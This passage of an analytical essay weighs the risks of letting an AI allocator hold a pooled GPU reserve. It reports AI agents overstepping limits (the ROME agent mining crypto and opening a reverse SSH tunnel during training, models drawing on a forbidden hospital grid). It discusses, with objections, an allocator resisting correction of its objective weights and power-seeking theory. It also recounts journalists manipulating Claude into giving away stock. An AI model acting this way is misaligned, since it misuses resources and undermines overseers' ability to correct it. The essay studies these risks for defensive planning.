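| Pool, four times the attack, no extra guarding | 9.1 | 7.5% |
| Pool, four times the attack, sixteen times the guarding | 0.6 | 0.5% |

Even the well-guarded pool has a large loss about 21 times as often as independent local reserves, but only about twice as often as local reserves with a shared fault. To close the gap with independent reserves, the organization would have to spend about 21 times as much on guarding as all the teams did together.

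The pool is easier to protect in the model if attackers weigh their effort against the prize. Suppose a single attacker puts in effort a against a guard effort of d, for a net gain of V·a/(a + d) − a, where V is the value of the prize. The attacker's best effort is √(V·d) − d, or zero once d is at least V. For an effort of 1 to be the best choice against a local guard of 49, the prize must be worth about 51. The pool would then be worth about 204, so a guard effort of about 204 would deter the attacker, which is about a quarter of the teams' existing guard effort.

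I would be wrong to rely on that.

Deterrence of this kind fails against a government that will spend whatever it takes to capture the pool, and sixteen times the staff rarely makes one system sixteen times as hard to break into. Attacks may also be getting easier. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, told the Oxford Union that thieves hack crypto businesses three or four times a day and that AI is helping them (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). If easier attacks led attackers to double their effort against the well-guarded pool, its chance of capture would double to about 1%.

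### The Binance theft

Zhao was speaking a week after thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. An exchange pools its customers' coins in wallets it controls. The coins are deposits, not spare funds, but the exchange resembles a central reserve because a few people and programs can move a very large stock.

The theft took five months to prepare. According to Binance, as reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool in June. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they offered another engineer a job at a fake company and sent a coding test containing malware. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control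 of two wallet developers' systems.

On October 29 the attackers ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of the wallets. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets. Because the attackers could empty all five through one service, the nominally separate wallets were as exposed to capture as a single stock.

A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets (*Binance*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026). That limit didn't help much, because the attackers used one wallet developer's computer and credentials stolen from another. Binance tried to suspend withdrawals, but coins were still leaving nearly four hours after the first theft.

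Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with it, partly because they mean different things:

- Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff use of AI coding tools. The engineer in June was trying to install one when a malicious advertisement led to the tampered software. But the software that carried the malware was Homebrew, an ordinary tool for installing programs, and the same trick would have worked on someone who wanted it for any other reason.

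- Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, regards the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool as the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says "None of it required a model."

- Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but takes its speed as a sign that the thieves used AI to improve their methods. Security experts also believe that North Korean hackers, whom the FBI blames for the theft, use AI to research and deceive their targets, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). North Korea denies involvement.

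Segal's reading fits the published sequence best. The AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, but no one has reported that it had authority over the wallets. The theft is so far weak evidence about AI allocators and better evidence about large stocks in general. It does suggest that an AI system inside an organization can help an intruder even when its job is unrelated to the reserve. The thieves would have needed several fewer steps if there had been an AI allocator with its own credentials.

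Binance depended mostly on other companies to recover the stolen money. Roberts reports that Tether, Circle and Coinbase froze about $2.5 billion in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. By November 3, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, or 45% of what the thieves took. Binance promised to repay its customers in full and drew part of the money from reserve funds for its derivatives business. Those funds were available because the thieves had not taken them too.

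### Threats from inside

The guard effort in a/(a + d) protects the reserve from outsiders. It doesn't protect against an allocator that already holds the credentials, or against the operators who write its instructions and install its updates. A firewall lets them through because their work requires it. If insiders account for half a percentage point of the pool's yearly risk of capture, no amount of perimeter guarding can bring the total below 0.5%.

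Pooling can lower or raise this risk. One central reserve needs fewer operators than sixteen local ones, so the organization can check each operator more carefully. But a dishonest operator can take 120 GPUs instead of 30, and outsiders have more reason to offer a bribe. Dividing the stock or the keys to it limits what any one insider can take. An AI that resists losing the stock is a different kind of insider threat.

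Albania gives an example of trouble among the operators of a public AI system. Its National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) launched an AI assistant called Diella in January 2025 to help citizens with online services. That September, as part of a campaign against corruption, the government made Diella a minister of state with a role in public procurement, on the idea that software would be harder to bribe than officials.

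Prosecutors have since opened a major investigation into AKSHI's own procurement, according to *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, an article in the Albanian newspaper Gazeta Telegraf that recounts reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The headline mentions bribes in wine boxes. One of the accused, who owns a group of technology companies, is a fugitive. Diella still holds its post.

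The accusations are unproven, and they concern how people at and around the agency handled contracts, not tampering with Diella. The case therefore isn't an example of a captured AI allocator. It does show why software's inability to take bribes is little reassurance, since the people who build and maintain the software can take them and could change what it does without breaking in.

### What clearing houses show

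In finance, clearing houses have long held pooled reserves. When two dealers trade a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, a clearing house can step between them, buying from the seller and selling to the buyer. If one dealer fails, the clearing house still pays the other, using the failed dealer's collateral, its own capital, and a central reserve that all its members pay into.

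A clearing house can also reduce how much dealers owe each other. Suppose dealer A would lose $100 million if B failed, B would lose the same if C failed, and C would lose the same if A failed. With a clearing house in the middle, the three debts cancel. Similarly, in the GPU pool, one team's rise in demand offsets another's fall.

Clearing only one type of contract can undo offsets between different types. In an example from Duffie and Zhu's 2009 draft of *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, dealer A is exposed to dealer B by $100 million on credit default swaps (a form of insurance against a borrower's default), and B is exposed to A by $150 million on interest-rate swaps. These exposures offset each other, so the most either dealer can lose is $50 million. If only the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, they no longer offset the interest-rate swaps,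 and the maximum loss between the two dealers rises to $150 million.

Duffie and Zhu worked out when the gain outweighs the loss. With N similar dealers and K equally risky classes of derivatives, all independent, clearing one class lowers a dealer's average exposure only if

K < N²/(4(N − 1)).

With two classes, at least seven dealers must take part, and with four classes, at least fifteen. The published version, Duffie and Zhu (2011), adds that clearing different classes in separate clearing houses always leaves dealers more exposed than clearing them all in one. The search for savings therefore favors a single, larger clearing house, just as it favors a single pool of GPUs.

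Concentration rises at the same time. With twenty dealers and five classes, moving one class to a clearing house lowers a dealer's average total exposure by only about 0.3%, according to the formula, but the dealer's exposure to the clearing house is nearly twice what its exposure to any single dealer had been. With ten dealers, the average exposure rises by about 4% and the largest single exposure by 34%. Duffie and Zhu warn that any reduction in average exposure brings more concentration, which somebody then has to manage. They also note that clearing houses failed in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987.

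A New York Fed paper by Garratt and Zimmerman found that a clearing house is unlikely to help when a market relies on a few key dealers, according to the summary in *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)*. Pooling should likewise help less than the square-root rule predicts in an organization where two or three teams account for most of the need for spare GPUs.

Members of a pool can lose money even when nobody has captured it. In September 2018 a Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm after a bet on the gap between Nordic and German power prices went wrong. By Nasdaq's figures, the losses exceeded the trader's collateral by €114 million. The clearing house paid the first €7 million from its own capital, and the other €107 million came from the other members' default fund.

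With the fund's help, the clearing house survived and met its obligations. But firms that had no part in the bet paid for it, and the trader who made it was a member in good standing until the default, not an intruder. Sweden's financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor over failings it found in a review after the default. The clearing house had set the collateral requirement, and it bore about 6% of the loss when the collateral turned out to be too small. An AI allocator would bear none of the loss if it misjudged a risk to the pool, so the organization can't count on a financial stake to make it careful.

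## How an AI allocator can send resources to the wrong place

Nasdaq Clearing lost its members' money through misjudgment, not theft, and an AI allocator could misdirect GPUs in the same way. Each release from the pool takes four steps, and any of them can go wrong. First, a team reports how many GPUs it needs, and it may overstate the number. The allocator then estimates what the GPUs would be worth there, which it may misjudge. Next, it divides the available GPUs among the competing requests, and it may do this badly even if its estimates are good. Later, it uses the results to judge new requests, but it may learn the wrong lesson from them.

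### Requests that cost nothing

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the pool has 60 GPUs left, team A needs 60 and team B needs 30. The allocator can't meet both requests, so it divides the GPUs in proportion to them, giving A 40 and B 20. If B asks for 60 instead, each team gets 30, which is all that B needs and half of what A needs. A can restore the original split by asking for 120, but the requests then total 180, twice what the teams need. An allocator that treats requests as actual need will calculate a shortage of 120 GPUs when the real shortage is 30.

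Teams can also overstate their needs without meaning to mislead anyone. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes a cluster whose users must state how much memory each job needs. A job may fail if the figure is too low, so users routinely add large safety margins. The cluster now shows users what similar jobs used in the past, just before they submit a new one. This can correct honest overestimates, but it doesn't give teams that exaggerate on purpose any reason to stop.

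If the allocator asks for evidence of need, teams can inflate that too. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) models applicants who can exaggerate their merit, with effort proportional to the exaggeration. The planner wants to reward merit without provoking a wasteful contest in exaggeration. In an example with two applicants and one item, the planner does best by giving the item to the applicant with the stronger evidence, unless both fall in a middle range. In that range, it should draw lots, with better odds for the more deserving applicant. The lottery sometimes picks the weaker applicant, but middling applicants no longer gain by inflating their evidence, and strong ones need less effort to stand out.

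When AI agents write the requests, η may be close to zero, because they can write a longer and more persuasive justification in seconds. The allocator would then learn little from the justifications and would need evidence that teams can't easily create just for the request, such as records of past jobs.

### Charging for use and checking forecasts

Google charges its teams for chips in an internal currency. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which allocates several hundred thousand AI chips for training models. Administrators decide how much weight each business unit has and how many credits each team gets. About once a minute, software sets a price for each type of chip so that demand matches supply.

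*Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a market of this kind. At a price of p, a team with c credits that wants at most d GPUs receives d or c/p, whichever is smaller. Suppose A has 600 credits, B has 300, and 60 GPUs are available. The price is 15 credits, so A gets 40 GPUs and B gets 20. If B now claims to need 60, it still gets 20, because its credits don't buy any more. If B's work can wait, B can save its credits for another week. The price then falls to 10, and A gets all 60.

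Credits restrain a team only if it has something better to spend them on. If they expired every week, B would lose nothing by buying GPUs it hardly needed. Teams also have a reason to exaggerate their importance when administrators hand out credits, which happens much less often than once a minute. An administrator can give one team more credits without taking any from another, which Sivan and colleagues count as an advantage, but the number of chips stays the same. In the example, doubling A's credits raises the price to 25 and cuts B from 20 GPUs to 12.

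Prices can also reveal information that a request would not contain. In 2009, Google was experimenting with a market for computing capacity. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, report that some users paid large premiums for capacity in crowded clusters, which showed how costly it would have been for them to rework their jobs and move.

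The allocator can also discourage exaggeration by comparing each team's past requests with what it used. If B asked for 60 GPUs last time and used 30, the allocator can count its next request for 60 as 30, which brings back the split of 40 and 20. But exaggeration doesn't show up in a team's record when GPUs are scarce. In the first example, B asked for 60, received 30 and used them all. The allocator can test a forecast properly only in weeks when the pool has enough for everyone. Even then, a team can protect its record by running jobs that nobody needs.

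### How well AI models divide a budget

Even if every request is honest, the allocator still has to work out where the next GPU would do the most good. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) tested this on a very small scale, with budgets of a cent or two per task. Four phases of an AI coding system shared each budget: planning, breaking the plan into parts, writing the code, and refining it. GPT-4o-mini did the first three. GPT-4o, which costs about 17 times as much per call, did the refining and acted as the allocator.

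In one arrangement, GPT-4o chose how to split the money between phases. With ZEBRA, it only estimated how much each phase would contribute if given x dollars, using the curve a(1 − e^(−bx)), where a is the most the phase can contribute and b sets how quickly extra money stops helping. An ordinary program, the solver, then found the best split. In the simpler of two versions, the solver shifts money between phases until another dollar would add the same value, a·b·e^(−bx), in every phase that receives any.

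Hamri and Talgam-Cohen ran 150 programming tasks 15 times each, with half the money the system would have spent without a limit. The better version of ZEBRA kept 94.4% of the unrestricted quality, compared with 88.1% when GPT-4o split the budget itself. GPT-4o gave about half the budget to refining on both easy and hard tasks, while ZEBRA's solver gave it 30–45% on easy tasks and 60–66% on harder ones. GPT-4o also produced the estimated curves that the solver used. These were informative, since results got significantly worse when each task was given another task's curves. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been better at judging the phases than at dividing money between them.

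Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also gave GPT-4o the finished curves and asked it to choose the split. Over 15 runs of one task, GPT-4o assigned an average of $0.0073 to refining, while the solver assigned $0.0131. The solver's split produced a program that passed more than half the tests in nine runs, and GPT-4o's split did so in two. Under GPT-4o's split, the refining model tended to run out of money before it finished writing the corrected program.

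That comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o. The solver used a refining curve adjusted for that phase's higher price, while the prompt printed in the paper gives GPT-4o the unadjusted curve and mentions the price only in a note. By my calculation, the best amount for refining on the printed curves is about $0.0074, close to what GPT-4o chose, so it probably erred by not adjusting the curve for the price. The gap between 94.4% and 88.1% doesn't depend on this prompt, and ZEBRA also did better on a subset of 60 tasks when a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the allocator.

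*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models and gives detailed results for six. In each contest, a model had to solve six problems on one shared budget, set at either 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit. There were 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. The models took them once without tools, on a budget of tokens, and once with tools, on a budget of actions.

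Wang and colleagues had also run every problem on its own at several budget levels, five times at each. From those runs they worked out how many problems the model could have solved with the best possible division of the same budget. The results in programming for two of the models were:

| Average number solved out of six | 20% budget | Best division | 80% budget | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
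| GPT-5.5, no tools | 0.68 | 1.28 | 2.60 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 0.60 | 1.88 | 2.68 | 3.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with tools | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

In 72 comparisons across six models, three fields, two budgets and two settings, the best division of the budget beat the model's own 71 times and tied once. This is a harsh standard because it relies on results that no allocator could know in advance, but some of the mistakes were avoidable. Without tools and on the 20% budget, the models used between 21% and 53% of their output on whichever problem came first, although the order was random. An allocator with the same habit would favor teams that ask early.

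A more capable model is not necessarily a better allocator. Models with nearly the same score on an index of over fifty benchmarks differed as much in how well they divided a budget as models with scores further apart.

### Why an even split can waste the pool

Some AI models tend to divide things equally. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on this game, usually with $10, and collected up to 100 answers from each model in each setting. Most of the models typically gave away half, while people give away about 28% on average. Small changes in wording could greatly change how much a model gave. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

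Those models are old, and several were small even for their time. The game also makes the model one of the two claimants, so it can't distinguish generosity from a preference for equality. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and asked models to imagine being one of four pirates sharing a treasure. The models were more likely than people to accept divisions in which no pirate would prefer another's share. Here too the model was judging its own share, so neither experiment shows directly how a model would divide a reserve among others.

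If an AI allocator leaned towards equal shares, it could undo the benefit of pooling. Suppose four of the sixteen teams each need 30 extra GPUs this week and the rest need none. The pool of 120 can cover all four. An even split gives every team 7.5, so the four teams are each 22.5 short while 90 GPUs sit idle. The split in effect recreates the sixteen local reserves, each at a quarter of its old size.

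An even split works well only when the claimants can make similar use of what they get. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found that on questions requiring several pieces of information, equal thirds did as well as ZEBRA and clearly better than the split an AI model chose. On the programming tasks, equal quarters did worse than both ZEBRA and the AI model's split.

The results from Wang and colleagues depended on how tight the budget was. When the models worked without tools on the 80% budget, equal shares beat the model's own division for three of the six models according to the abstract, or four according to the results section. This comparison favors the equal split, because a problem counted as solved if any of several separate attempts had solved it within its share. On the 20% budget, an equal share for GPT-5.5 was 38 tokens per mathematics problem, which is rarely enough to solve one.

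### Learning from results

An allocator sees results only from the teams it supplied. If it underrates a team and gives it nothing, the team produces nothing that could correct the estimate. The allocator can guard against this by granting a few requests it ranks low, but the GPUs it assigns to them will often do less good than they would have elsewhere.

Results also help only if the allocator acts on them. With tools, the models in the contests could see their progress on each problem and the remaining budget. GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response, while the other four models did so in 38% to 63% of runs.

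Reallocating money partway through doesn't always help, either. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tried a version of ZEBRA that re-estimated the curves after the first two phases and divided the remaining money again. It scored 0.525 when GPT-4o first rated the work done so far and 0.501 without that rating, compared with 0.526 for the split fixed at the start. With only two phases left, there may have been too little to gain.

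### Talking the allocator round

Teams can also try to influence the allocator directly. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week test in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small shop in the newsroom. Claude started with $1,000, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers in the office chat.

At first Claude refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them took more than 140 messages to persuade Claude that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claude announced two hours of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told Claude to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claude also bought the PlayStation and gave it away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

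The second stage used a newer version of Claude, with another AI agent as its manager. Claude resisted for a while and identified a set of forged board minutes as a likely fraud. But after the two agents discussed the minutes, they accepted them, and everything was free again.

The reporters used the chat as intended and Claude remained in charge of the shop, so this was misdirection more than capture. A guard against stolen passwords would not have helped. The giveaways are better evidence than the purchases, because a person at the newspaper had to approve what Claude bought in the first stage.

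This was one shop with very little money, and the customers were trying to break it. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and Anthropic said that the version in the shop had fewer safeguards than its public ones. Newer models may well be harder to fool. But teams that depend on a central reserve would have more at stake than the shop's customers did, and they could keep trying to fool the allocator for years.

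### Letting AI write the rule

An organization can remove an AI's opportunity to misdirect individual allocations by having it design a rule that ordinary software then applies. AlphaEvolve found such a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centers. When a job is waiting, the rule scores each machine by comparing the processing power and memory the job needs with what the machine has free. A good match avoids leaving a machine with free memory that no job can use because the machine's processors are full.

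Because the rule is readable code, engineers can calculate the score for any job. They can also test the rule on last month's jobs and compare the results with the old rule's. The same inputs always give the same score, and teams can't change it by arguing their case because the software doesn't take appeals as input.

For the same reason, the rule can't account for anything outside its inputs. If a user has doubled a memory request to be safe, the rule treats the whole amount as needed. If the mix of jobs changes or a new type of chip arrives, the rule may do worse until somebody redesigns it. Finding a machine for each job is also easier than dividing a reserve, which requires deciding which team's work matters most. Google's chip market adapts more because its prices follow supply and demand, but people still have to decide how many credits each team deserves.

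A rule that helps with one kind of work can harm another. Wang and colleagues required three of the models to attempt every problem once before devoting more resources to any problem. With tools and a 20% budget, all three did better in programming, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 problems solved to 4.10. In abstract reasoning, the same rule cut Hy-3's result from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule helps in programming because a quick test of the code shows which problems deserve more effort.

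### When one error reaches every team

A local allocator that misjudges its team's needs can waste at most that team's 30 spare GPUs. A central allocator estimates the needs of sixteen teams, and the damage depends on whether its errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 8 GPUs each, the estimate of total need has a standard deviation of √16 × 8 = 32 GPUs. If the allocator overestimates every team's need by 8 GPUs, it overestimates the total by 128, more than the whole pool.

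Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested both kinds of error by distorting the curves the solver used. Large independent errors lowered the average score from 0.531 to 0.517. They then gave errors of the same size a shared component, so the curves tended to be wrong in the same direction. On a smaller set of tasks, these errors lowered the score from 0.538 to 0.488, and ZEBRA's splits did no better than GPT-4o's own.

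Local allocators that run on copies of one model could share such errors too. With a central allocator, one correction fixes the problem for all sixteen teams, but somebody has to notice it first. That may take a while if every team is short by about the same amount, because no team looks worse off than the rest.

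## Why an AI allocator might hold back or defend the reserve

An allocator can fail by keeping GPUs as well as by sending them to the wrong team. An allocator that holds GPUs back may still hand them all over as soon as someone orders it to, so holding back doesn't prove that it would defend the reserve.

An AI allocator might hold back or defend the reserve because of the objective people gave it, because unspent resources are generally useful, or because of habits it picked up in training.

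### When the objective calls for a large stock

Let c_u be the cost of lacking a GPU that somebody needs for a week, and c_o the cost of a GPU that sits idle for a week. Suppose the pool already covers all need with probability F. One more GPU then saves c_u with probability 1 − F and wastes c_o with probability F, so it is worth adding until the two balance. The best stock covers need with probability

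F = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

The combined need of the sixteen teams has a standard deviation of 60 GPUs, which gives these made-up pools:

| Cost of a missing GPU against an idle one | Weeks covered | Best pool | Average shortage per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 77 GPUs | 2.8 GPUs |
| 43 to 1 | 97.7% | 120 GPUs | 0.5 GPUs |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 140 GPUs | 0.2 GPUs |
| 999 to 1 | 99.9% | 185 GPUs | 0.02 GPUs |

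The pool of 120 in the running example therefore corresponds to a penalty of about 43 to 1. An allocator with a penalty of 999 to 1 would keep 65 more GPUs, and the teams might accuse it of hoarding. But a spreadsheet with the same weights would give the same number. The larger pool results from the weights, not from a desire for power, and people can shrink it by changing them.

Weights that nobody wrote down are harder to correct. The instruction "never let a team run short" gives idle GPUs no weight, so F is 1. A bell curve of demand has no upper limit, so no pool is large enough. A language model would presumably still choose a pool size, but nobody could work it out from the instruction. An allocator that learns from complaints may also drift toward giving idle GPUs no weight, since teams complain about shortages but hardly ever about idle GPUs.

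People can also use the formula to infer the penalty ratio from the size of the pool. A pool of 240 GPUs is four standard deviations, which would make sense only if the penalty for a missing GPU were over 30,000 times the penalty for an idle one. If the organization had set that ratio at 99 to 1, either the allocator's forecasts are badly off or something besides the objective is affecting how much it holds.

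The objective can also justify refusing a request. Suppose a team wants the last 30 GPUs for a week-long job worth 10, and the job can't wait. There is a 15% chance that tomorrow another team will need the same GPUs for work worth 100. Keeping them is worth 15 on average, more than the 10 from the job, so the allocator should refuse. In 85% of such cases, the GPUs will sit idle without benefit and the refused team will have a grievance.

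### The value of keeping options open

In that example, the GPUs were worth more unassigned because they could still go to either job. Some AI researchers think this holds very generally, because money and compute help with almost any goal. A capable AI system might therefore try to gather and keep them whatever its goal. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite number of states, a choice of actions in each, known chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common when the rewards could be almost anything.

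In their main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that has more places to stay. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state, V is the most reward the agent can collect from that state on, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If every reward is a random draw between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in the right-hand room with two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

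The theorem compares two actions, where the futures open after the first include a copy of those open after the second, with the states relabeled. Any reward function can be reshuffled by changing which state gets which reward. Under certain conditions on which states each action leads to, at least as many reshufflings favor the first action as favor the second. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is shut down can only stay in one state.

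A small example with GPUs works the same way. An allocator can commit its last 60 GPUs to job A today, or wait and choose between B and C tomorrow. The jobs are worth 3, 2 and 1, in an unknown order. Waiting is better in four of the six possible orders, because the best job is B or C. If a day's delay halved a job's value, waiting would be better in only two of the six. This loss from delay doesn't matter when only the long-run average counts. It matters a lot for GPUs, because their idle time can't be recovered, and less for money.

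The power gained from each extra option also shrinks quickly. If an agent can move freely among n places to stay, and the reward for each is drawn at random between 0 and 1, its power is n/(n + 1). Going from one place to two adds 0.17, while going from nine to ten adds 0.009.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't let an agent see the whole state and that trained systems rarely act optimally, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. When they say "most" in their results, they count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, although developers try to choose good rewards.

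### What survives the objections

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these results don't show that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money is useful for many goals, but people who want it don't necessarily rob banks, because they care about other things too. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include helping people.

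Thorstad also shows that the theorem's implications depend on how one counts states. If the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either engineers have an easy way to make agents retire, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one state, in which case counting states was a poor guide to what agents would do. The same problem arises with a reserve, since "the GPUs are back with their owners" could count as one state or as thousands.

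Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Someone who would help an old lady across the street would prefer to rob her if their values were reversed, but it isn't merely luck that they lack those reversed values. Training and upbringing make some values much more likely than others.

Only some of these objections apply to a pool of GPUs. Keeping 40 more GPUs than needed is closer to the everyday pursuit of money, which Thorstad accepts as normal, than to world domination, so the objection about degree is weak here. The objection about reshuffled values is stronger, because an organization trains or instructs its allocator to serve the teams, but it depends on how well the training works. Thorstad's evidence includes a chat in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed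 up cancer research. A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it can run code.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would still have some biases, including one toward choices that leave less to chance and one toward preserving their own desires. The first bias is directly relevant to reserves because a large stock can leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

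Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the thesis. Each situation gives an agent a set of lotteries (chances of various outcomes) to choose from. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If it extends the set in every direction, as extra money or compute might, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and would accept some risk to reach it. But Tarsney stresses that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they can't be ranked by power. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power, which a pool of 120 GPUs doesn't provide.

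Tarsney's framework suggests that option value is a better reason to expect an allocator to defend its reserve than to hold GPUs back from teams. Releasing GPUs to a team closes some possibilities and opens others, because the team produces something with them. Handing back 60 of 120 GPUs for nothing opens none, because an allocator with 120 can do whatever it could do with 60 by leaving the rest idle. An allocator with arbitrary goals would therefore have some reason to resist the cut and none to welcome it. But an allocator penalized for idle GPUs would gain by returning a surplus.

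A change of weights could give even that allocator a reason to resist. Suppose it counts each idle spare GPU as a penalty of 1 and each missing GPU as 99, and it holds 140 GPUs. People plan to change the weights to 9 to 1, which would cut the pool to 77. Judged by its current weights, the correction would be seriously harmful, raising the average weekly penalty from about 136 to about 337. Gallow's bias toward preserving desires also suggests that the allocator might resist. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, arguing that an agent doesn't fail its goal in the relevant sense merely by giving it up.

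That dispute is about what rationality requires, and a trained system may do something else. In practice, an organization needs to know whether the allocator can affect its own weights. An AI agent with an administrator's credentials might be able to, while a program that only computes the formula can't.

### Diverting compute without being asked

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the clearest case of an AI agent taking compute on its own initiative. The team built an agent called ROME and trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever scores well. During training, ROME could run code and use software tools inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems.

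While the AI agent ROME was being trained, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a misconfigured network, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and the model's activity logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that caused it.

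The AI agent ROME used GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. In one episode it also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer in. No task asked for or needed either action. The team later trained the model on examples of agents avoiding such hazards and tightened its restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

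The team calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but its account doesn't identify a goal that the mining served, how many GPUs it used, or how long it lasted. ROME was also a user of compute rather than an allocator, so it had no authority over what other teams received, and the team doesn't report that it resisted when people stepped in. The case is evidence that training can produce an agent that diverts GPUs unprompted, which is misdirection or a small capture rather than defense of a reserve.

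The team first noticed the mining through a firewall rather than the training results. This is a warning for anyone running an AI allocator, because mining has to communicate with the outside world, while an allocator that keeps 40 more GPUs than it should, or favors one team, creates no unusual traffic.

In 2026 OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which its agents changed settings on the company's own systems, which is closer to what an AI would have to do to defend a reserve.

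### What agents do when resources are scarce

Two simulations from 2025 tested how language models behave when running out of a resource means elimination. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) put four copies of a model in a 13-turn game. Each agent lost one unit of power a turn and needed 12.5 to last. It could draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, or take 10 from a forbidden grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes. The study tested eleven models, with ten runs at each of three levels of scarcity.

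At the most generous level, each agent began with 30 units, so none needed more. Judging by the published averages, agents running on ten of the eleven models still emptied or nearly emptied the 30-unit battery. Those running on OpenAI's o4-mini took about 296 units per run, mostly from the forbidden grid, though the whole group needed 50. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku was about 33.

The nearest thing to refusing a release came at the scarcest level, where each agent began with 10 units. The copies of Llama 3.3 70B acquired 64 more per run on average, which gave the group about twice what it needed to keep everyone going. Yet 13 of the 40 agents ran out, and none of the others ever transferred any power. (A transfer required both agents to be in the same room, and moving there took a turn.)

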